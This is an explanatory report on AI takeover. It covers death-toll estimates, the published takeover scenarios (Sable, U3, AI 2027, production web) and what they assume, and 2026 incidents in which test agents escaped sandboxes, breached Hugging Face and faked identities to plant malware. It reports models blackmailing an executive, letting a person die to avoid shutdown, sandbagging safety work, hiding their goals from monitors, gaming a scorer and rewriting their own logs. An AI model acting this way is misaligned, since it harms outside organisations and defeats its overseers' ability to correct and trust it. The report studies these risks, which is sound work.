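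Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human deaths after a takeover is a war between AI systems. One side might strip Earth for materials or ruin its climate to grow a few days faster, because that could decide the war, even though it would bring almost no benefit to a civilisation as a whole. Soares expects a single AI to gain such a lead that any fighting would be brief. A weak AI system may be more dangerous to people in this respect than a strong one, because it might have to threaten or kill large numbers of people to prevail.

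### Estimates of the death toll

Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He counts anyone the systems alter beyond recognition without consent as dead. He estimates a 25% chance of human extinction and that, on average, about half of all living people would die.

Greenblatt starts with industrial growth, which would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to prevent it. Keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It could care about people itself, or expect someone else, perhaps an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them. He thinks there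 is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AI might be impatient, locked in a race with other AI systems, or never get round to saving people. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and saves people from industrial growth. He then raises his estimate of people's chances of surviving that growth a little, because some AI systems might care much more than slightly, and others might not want to expand so fast.

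| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Seizing and holding power | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industrial growth has not already killed everyone. Together the three causes give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases Greenblatt expects around 35% of people to die, so the overall expected share of deaths is about one half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the inputs are guesses. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little about people, which would make extinction far more likely.

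In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin objects to how Greenblatt's forecast distributes probability across death tolls. He expects either few people or nearly everyone to die. He argues that people facing boiling oceans would fight back, and would either win or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Societies also tend to hold up under attack until their hospitals, power grids and armies fail, after which deaths rise steeply. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill an intermediate share. He gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die.

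The airliner comparison is weak because all the passengers are in the same crash, whereas humanity is spread over a planet. A pandemic can easily kill a third of the population and leave the rest alive. Levin's point about resistance is harder to dismiss, since an AI that spared people out of mild concern might stop doing so once they became a serious nuisance.

Greenblatt, Christiano and Levin agree that the answer makes little difference to how hard people should try to prevent a takeover. Even if everyone survived, humanity would have lost control of its future, perhaps permanently.

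### What models do when lives are at stake

Several experiments have examined how existing models treat human lives, though nobody can observe an AI that has already taken control. The best known, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one test, a model with access to company email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

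In a more extreme version, the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room where oxygen and temperature had reached lethal levels, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. In passages that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, Anthropic attributes the harmful behaviour across its tests to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than error, and says it knew of no such case in real use.

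Anthropic called the lethal scenario extremely contrived. The researchers closed off milder options and placed the threat and the means of escape side by side, so a model might have concluded that it was expected to commit a crime as part of a story. However, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in only 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably a test. That makes it hard to believe it was merely playing along. Models also often acknowledged in their reasoning that the act was wrong before going ahead, so they seem to have given the victim too little weight rather than none.

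Newer models do much better on this test. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in it. Better training may explain this, but the scenario is now famous, and a model that recognises it can easily give the right answer.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how models value lives. They asked a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and repeated each question with the options in reverse order. They then looked for the set of values that best explained the choices. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

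The ratio of ten is less precise than it sounds. The method assumes that each extra life adds less value than the one before, so going from one life to ten counts as much as going from ten to a hundred. On this scale, a moderate difference in how a model ranks two groups becomes a large exchange rate. GPT-4o also had to pick an answer to each question, and its choices had no consequences, so they show little about what it would do as an agent. But if the answers do reflect real values, GPT-4o values people unequally, which is closer to the faint and distorted concern that Christiano and Soares argue over than to complete indifference.

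Training a model to write insecure code can make it openly hostile to people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples contained nothing about people or ethics. On a selected set of eight open questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a class, so the flaws alone did not cause it. The training seems to have taught the model to act like someone who would secretly sabotage a user's work. The version that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases.

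The argument from indifference would not lead us to expect this result, because a system that saw people as crabgrass would have no reason to talk about enslaving them. The result fits better with Levin's view that models which defy people have usually lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. He infers that a rogue superintelligence might kill people even if doing so badly harmed it. If so, people would not be safe merely because sparing them would take few resources. Talking about enslaving humanity is very different from attempting it, and the persona may be fairly easy to remove from current models. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore a model's normal behaviour.

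## How do the published scenarios run, and what does each assume?

Several writers have described how an AI system that wanted power and disregarded people might go from running on its developer's computers to controlling the world. In the fast versions, one system surpasses everyone else within a few years at most and then takes control. In the slow versions, people hand their affairs to many AI systems and eventually find that they can't take back control.

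### One system pulls ahead

Most of the fast stories follow a pattern that Nick Bostrom laid out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It has four phases:

1. Researchers build an AI that can improve itself a little but still depends on them for most of the work.
2. The AI becomes better at AI research than they are. Each improvement helps it find the next, and it soon becomes a superintelligence.
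3. It prepares in secret. It makes a plan, pretends to be cooperative, and gains more access and computing power, either by persuading its keepers or by getting round their security.
4. It acts openly once it no longer needs to hide. It might kill people directly, or they might die because it covers the planet with its own factories and power plants.

The last phase requires a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others combined. Bostrom argues that an AI's chance of getting one depends on how long the second phase lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next. He found that gaps of a few months to a few years were typical for strategically important technologies. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If the second phase took days, the leading AI would almost certainly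 finish it before its nearest rival had started, but over decades several projects would go through it at the same time and none would get far ahead.

The United States did not try to conquer the world during its four years as the only nuclear power, so an actor with a huge advantage may choose not to use it. Bostrom thinks an AI might show less restraint. American leaders could not be sure of the outcome, had moral objections and needed other people's cooperation. A single system with a clear goal might face none of these obstacles.

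Bostrom's story requires a fast second phase, successful concealment in the third, and some technology that lets the AI replace human labour soon after the fourth begins. He has in mind microscopic machines that could build almost anything, including more of themselves, but nobody has made such machines. His AI is also superintelligent before it does anything hostile, so he can leave out most of the details of how it wins, which makes the story hard to check.

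### Escape from the developer

Later scenarios give more detail. A third of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic has just finished training. While working through a large set of maths problems on a huge number of chips, Sable concludes that it would get more of what it wants without supervision. It copies its weights out of the company and runs them on computers that nobody associates with it. This is rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves and pay for or seize their own computing power. Sable earns and steals money, hires people who don't know who they are working for, and obstructs rival AI projects.

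At this point Sable is not a superintelligence and still needs human workers. It causes a pandemic that comes in several waves and gives people cancer. Companies and governments devote more and more chips to AI systems that look for treatments, and robots take over the work of people who have died. After that, Sable works out how to make itself far more intelligent. The remaining people die as its machines use up the planet.

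Yudkowsky and Soares describe the Sable scenario as an especially slow and comprehensible version of what could happen. But in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its notes to a 40-minute video version, AI in Context points out that they gave Sable several abilities that the most powerful models lacked at the time. Models could plausibly gain these abilities within a few years. For example, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words, which makes its plans much harder for Galvanic to read.

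*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a similar scenario that differs in the middle. A company uses its AI models to train better ones, producing a system called U3 that comes to do most of the company's research. Staff worry about U3's goals and can't follow its reasoning, but the company continues because of commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 secretly takes control of the computers it runs on. This is a rogue deployment, meaning AI agents running without human knowledge or permission.

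From there U3 spreads copies of itself abroad and uses false intelligence to start a war between the United States and China. It then releases biological weapons and offers protection to survivors who will work for it. After it wins, it keeps a small number of people alive in sealed enclosures, because doing so takes almost none of its resources.

Both stories require an AI that can act against its makers' wishes for months without anyone stopping it, and both depend heavily on a pathogen. The pathogen lets a system with no army weaken every country at once, but it also threatens the people who make the chips and run the power stations. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the disease kills slowly enough for robots to replace these workers, while in Clymer's, some of the survivors change sides. Either plan could fail if the disease killed too many of the people the AI still needed or if the survivors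 refused to cooperate.

### Taking over from the inside

An AI might do better to stay with its developer than to escape. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, which they considered more likely, the AI gains control of the world mainly by being useful to the company that made it.

The fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its models have made algorithmic progress 50% faster. In February 2027 China steals the weights of its best model, which makes the race much closer. In March a new model, Agent-3, writes code better than any person, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-4 follows in September, and its 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a two-month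 lead would equal more than eight years of research at the old rate, so a decisive strategic advantage would not require Bostrom's takeoff of a few days.

OpenBrain could check only some of its models' statements during training, so training rewarded Agent-4 for seeming honest as well as for being honest. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it gives human preferences almost no weight. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. The safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, and somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because China is only two months behind.

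Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Agent-5 gains authority mostly by giving good advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that Agent-5 could talk anyone into anything. They think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs factory construction, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace deal and design a joint successor that is supposed to serve both countries but serves the AIs. By 2030 the successor has run out of space. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

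In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained why Agent-4 stays inside the company instead of escaping. The leading companies own most of the chips, so an AI that escaped would soon fall behind the ones still inside, and people who noticed it would unite against it. By staying, it can get the company, and later the government, to do what it wants. Lifland thinks the case for escaping is strongest for an AI that can't pass its goals on to the next model, because the company will replace it even if it stays.

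So the race ending assumes that Agent-4 can give a new AI the intended goals, which its makers failed to do. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why something so hard for people should be easy for Agent-4. Lifland replied that Agent-4 could put perhaps 1,000 times as much high-quality thought into it. He added that passing on goals a model already has might be easier than instilling different ones. Both replies are reasonable, but neither is based on an experiment, and if they are wrong, Agent-4 has much less reason to wait.

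The story also depends on the models' reasoning being unreadable. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected companies to let models think in long strings of numbers by 2027 because it would be more efficient. They say that if models still reason mostly in honest English when they automate AI research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more optimistic.

A third assumption, that OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, has already weakened. It seemed natural when the team began writing in early 2024, when OpenAI appeared to be in the lead, but Lifland told AXRP that he now expects a closer race. This could make escape even less attractive to a misaligned AI, because other companies' systems could help look for the escaped AI. But he also suspects that the government would favour one company, which could then crush the rest. *What Happens When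 Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a separate story from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, starts with a four-way race. Lifland says that in this story an AI arranges its own theft by China.

Lifland explains the delay between superintelligence in December 2027 and the killings in 2030 by saying that people have already lost by the end of 2027, so the AI risks little by waiting until its robots can keep everything running. He admitted that the team had not thought hard about the exact timing. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50% because, like Christiano, he thinks it would give up very little by sparing people.

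### How the dates have moved

The year in the title, which has attracted more attention than anything else in *AI 2027*, was the team's most likely single year for AI that outperforms people at everything. Their median estimates were somewhat later, and in July 2025 they pushed back their median for a superhuman coder by about 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with actual events and found that measurable progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026.

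The estimates then began to move earlier. In April, Kokotajlo brought his median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened the team's timelines slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, so by that measure reality is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers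 deliberately slow down.

This result supports the first half of the scenario, though it also shows that the team's forecasts can be far off in either direction. The pace of research is not much evidence about the second half, which depends on whether an AI would scheme against its developer, whether a committee would vote to continue, and how quickly robots could build more robots.

### Losing control to many systems

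In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano describes two failures, the second of which grows out of the first. He rejects the image of a single AI taking its makers by surprise.

The first concerns goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train an AI to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce the number of crimes people report than the number that happen. As AI takes over more decisions, police forces become very good at creating a false sense of security, and companies at manipulating customers and regulators. People correct each problem for a while, but the corrections also come to depend on AI. Many people get richer, and people may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

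The second failure is more like a takeover. Developers try out enormous numbers of systems and keep the ones that perform well. Some of the systems they try may seek influence for its own sake, and these will perform well because good performance is how a system gains influence. If people then favour systems that seem harmless, an influence-seeking system does best by seeming harmless. Christiano says he doesn't know how common such systems would be.

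In the scenario Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, influence-seeking systems do useful work for a long time. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack disrupts some of them. Their failures disrupt others, and the influence-seeking systems stop behaving as intended because they now gain more by competing for control of what is left. This could also happen quietly, with an automated army one day ignoring an order from its generals.

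This account assumes that influence-seekers are common and hard to detect, and that people depend on them almost everywhere. It doesn't require a sudden leap in ability or a central plan. It does require a reason for the influence-seekers to turn against people at about the same time, and in Christiano's version a single crisis changes the incentives for all of them. If most systems were trustworthy and continued to work, people might recover. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that people currently have to understand a task quite well before they can deploy AI to do it, but that AI could take over that job as well.

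Some readers took the essay to mean that nobody would use force. One commenter objected that by this stage every effective army would consist of robots, so the systems that fail would include the ones with weapons. In Christiano's scenario, people have already put AI systems in charge of the physical world, so the systems don't have to find a way into it from computers.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes ways humanity could die out without any one person or AI being the cause. In the best-known version, companies automate their management and then the rest of their work. They trade increasingly with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. It keeps growing and uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Any company that held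 back would lose business to the others.

Critch argues that competitive pressure would make even a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders carry on until they died, because the pressure acts on every company whatever its AI's goals. But shareholders and governments would have strong reasons to agree on limits once farmland started to disappear. The scenario therefore also assumes a political failure, in which they either cannot agree or have lost the power to enforce an agreement.

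*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in all three. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and citizens with less political influence find it harder to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe even if no single advance in AI is transformative and no system has hostile goals.

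*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path in a flowchart. AI becomes capable and spreads, people lose paid work, and eventually they can't afford what they need to live. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption seems to be their weakest point. Mass unemployment would anger many people while they could still vote, and they could demand a slowdown or a share of the profits. A gradual process gives people more time to notice and react than Sable or U3 would, although competition between countries might prevent them from using that time.

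### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Capability needed | Speed | One system or many | Secrecy | Where it runs | Step into the physical world | Fate of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's four phases | Superintelligence | Possibly days | One | Until it strikes | Developer's computers, then elsewhere | Machines it designs itself | Extinction |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | Strong in many fields; superintelligence at the end | Months or years | One, in many copies | Until near the end | Rented or stolen computers | Hired people, a pathogen, then robots | Extinction |
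| Clymer's U3 | Superintelligence | About two years | One, in many copies | Until it attacks | Inside the developer, then abroad | War, a pathogen and human helpers | Most die; a few live in captivity |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superintelligence | About three years | One in each country, later merged | Hides its goals but works openly | Developer's data centres, then government and industry | People build factories that make robots | Extinction, with brain scans kept |
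| Christiano's *What failure looks like* | Able to run institutions | Years, then a sudden collapse | Many | Each seems harmless; no shared plot | Wherever people use AI | People have already automated police and armies | Permanent loss of control |
| Critch's production web | Able to run whole companies | Years or decades | Many | None needed | Companies | Companies' own factories | Extinction as resources run out |
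| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Better or cheaper than people at most work | Years or decades | Many | None needed | Economy, culture and the state | People hand over the work | Loss of influence, perhaps extinction |

All seven scenarios assume that AI will eventually be able to do the work that keeps a society going, because otherwise people could not become dispensable. They also assume that people fail to stop the process while they still can. In most of them, competition is the reason. OpenBrain fears China, Clymer's company fears its rivals, and Critch's companies fear one another. Bostrom's scenario and the Sable scenario rely more on people not knowing what is happening.

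Only some of the scenarios assume misalignment. In those by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, each AI may do roughly what its owner asks. If developers could reliably control their models, that would be a strong reason to dismiss the Sable scenario, but not the production web.

Only the fast scenarios require an AI that improves much faster than its rivals do, or faster than its overseers can follow. They also require the AI to have long-term goals of its own, conceal them successfully, and have a way to defeat people who would fight back if they understood what was happening. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that a large enough number of AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them were superintelligent, which would make the first requirement less strict.

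*AI 2027* falls between the two groups. Its AI gains ability as quickly as any in the fast stories, but it takes power much as Christiano's systems do, by becoming indispensable. Christiano expected this sort of overlap. He wrote that if progress were fast enough, his two failures would still occur, but inside a single AI laboratory rather than across the world.

### Why detail can mislead

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely but often more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in the early 1980s. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be broken off. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario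 required the same break in relations and an invasion as well.

The same arithmetic applies to takeover scenarios. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening. A reader who finds every step believable may well estimate a much higher chance.

Critics have made a similar complaint about Sable. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory, parables and a long piece of fiction where readers would expect evidence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found that many of the book's examples don't quite make sense and that it doesn't fully explain its premises. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that the book presents Sable with suitable caveats, as one example of how things might go. That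 is a fair point, but caveats may do little to weaken the effect of a good story. A commenter on Christiano's essay, a much less vivid account, also worried that readers would take one risk for the only one.

Kokotajlo and colleagues know that their exact plot won't happen. They argue that writing it out forced them to face questions that a general claim would let them avoid. They say much of the project's value would have been lost if they had only asserted that a superintelligence would find some way to win. The specific plot also lets other people disagree with a particular step and later check who was right.

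Their experience largely supports this. The race ending specifies one company with a clear lead, an AI that can align its successor, and a wait until 2030, so Filan could ask about each of these, and Lifland conceded some points about the lead and the wait. Outside critics found faults in the timelines model, and the team corrected some of them. The team also tried to write a happy ending that would still work if aligning AI took longer than a few months, but couldn't find one they believed in. Trying to write that ending taught them something about their assumptions that they might not have learned from an abstract argument.

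But a detailed story is also hard to revise. By the time the scenario was published, the team suspected that several companies might be about equally advanced. They kept a single leader because changing that would have meant rewriting almost everything after it. Lifland was also disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios other people wrote in response. Readers can easily see a story's weaknesses but may still remember the story better than the correction.

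Lifland points out that always choosing the likeliest outcome can also make a scenario unrealistically calm. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who writes this way will describe three years in which nothing extraordinary happens, even though the chance of at least one such event is about 67%. The team gave their AI the goals they considered most likely, but Lifland recalls that they put the chance of those goals at only 10% or 20%, because an AI's exact goals are hard to predict.

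This defends the inclusion of unlikely details, but estimating the chance of a takeover still means combining all the ways it could happen. Christiano wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely" and based his argument on the general pattern instead. If ten independent stories each had a 5% chance of coming true, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. But the published stories are not independent. If they all require people to fail to intervene in time, and there is a 10% chance of that, then the chance that at least one comes true can't exceed 10%.

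## What have AI systems already done that resembles these scenarios?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. This incident resembles the scenarios above more closely than any other that developers have disclosed.

### How the Hugging Face incident unfolded

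The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service, and they used this service to get out of their sandboxes.

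The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the shared service on 12 May asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this at the time. After a security alert on 27 June, staff found agents using the service as a message board during an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

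In early July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet know that the message board existed. By 8 July, agents had made a new one.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, reconstructs the following days. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available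 GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them with the others. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to break into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories and limited internal data. Early on 12 July many of the agents suddenly stopped, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

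Hugging Face had caught the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and a day later OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. The agents had been inside another company's systems more than a week earlier. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

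### What the agents were after

The investigators found that the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that many of them had no legitimate way to pass. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, an unintended result of how they built the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

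Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to every task. But they had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. Instead, they spent days trying to disguise how they had obtained the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

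METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computers that agents could share | 66 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
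| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. Still, the theory of instrumental convergence would predict the third row, because access and credentials help with almost any goal. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected whatever might be useful to the group. Pursuing a test score, which is a very modest goal, was enough to produce this behaviour.

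More surprisingly, coordinators recruited agents for experiments that would probably end those agents' runs and fail their tasks, but would give the others information about the scorer. One agent, which still had a very large computing budget, hesitated but agreed after reasoning that its own chance of passing was probably close to zero. Russell's coffee robot would behave in much the same way once it had no chance of getting the coffee. But some agents took part even though they expected to gain nothing, and described their actions as altruistic. OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation came from training that taught agents to work in teams.

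Agents often noted that Hugging Face was outside the limits of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another questioned whether it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted an authorisation with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did. About 7% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined altered the record of their own actions, in small and obvious tests of a way to fool the scorer.

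METR's account has its own limits. METR spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details. METR had far too many transcripts to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. The model's analyses often reflected the point of view of the agent under review, which may have made the agents look better than they were. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

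### The other incidents of that summer

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

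Each incident involved a different model, and the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.
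- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real, and it stopped.

The model that stopped was the newest of the three. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns against concluding much from three cases that were not designed as a comparison.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found a similar problem on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

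In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When a bystander said publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote its earlier activity to look harmless (Constantin, 2026, *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*). The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people prevented it.

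Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI (2026) said in a statement on 4 August that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also disclosed that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target. Constantin counted at least four such disclosures in a month.

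Of these agents, only those in OpenAI's own tests defeated the barriers around them. Irregular's test environment had an open connection by mistake, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose so that agents could download tools. Even so, news reports such as ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) often described all of the agents as having escaped.

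### How close the incidents come to the scenarios

Hundreds of the July agents divided up work without any human arranging it, a scale of coordination that previously existed only in fiction. During its active periods, one agent issued roughly 10% of all assignments on the message board. Agents agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing a plan, and at least 19 of them used cryptographic signatures to prove who had sent a message. But they also duplicated one another's work and ignored requests to pause. They were much less unified than Sable or U3, whose copies pursue a single plan.

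The agents were also persistent. When OpenAI erased the message board, agents rebuilt it, and agents that were running out of computing budget passed their notes to others that had more. But this doesn't show that they could survive removal, which a takeover would require. They ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. None of the published accounts describes an agent copying its weights to an outside machine, and Anthropic states that its models did not.

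The agents had administrator access to parts of two companies' systems, which gave them some control over machines. There is no sign that they used that control to run anything people depend on. One agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials.

The incidents differ most from the fast scenarios in how much the AI systems concealed. Sable and Agent-4 hide their plans from their developers for months. The July agents frequently worked out how to get past automated security checks, but METR found that they seldom reasoned about hiding from people. They also wrote their reasoning in mostly plain English, which let investigators reconstruct their motives. *AI 2027* assumes that developers will have lost the ability to read an AI's reasoning this way by the time it matters. The people Mythos 5 deceived were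 strangers who stood between it and its goal, not its supervisors.

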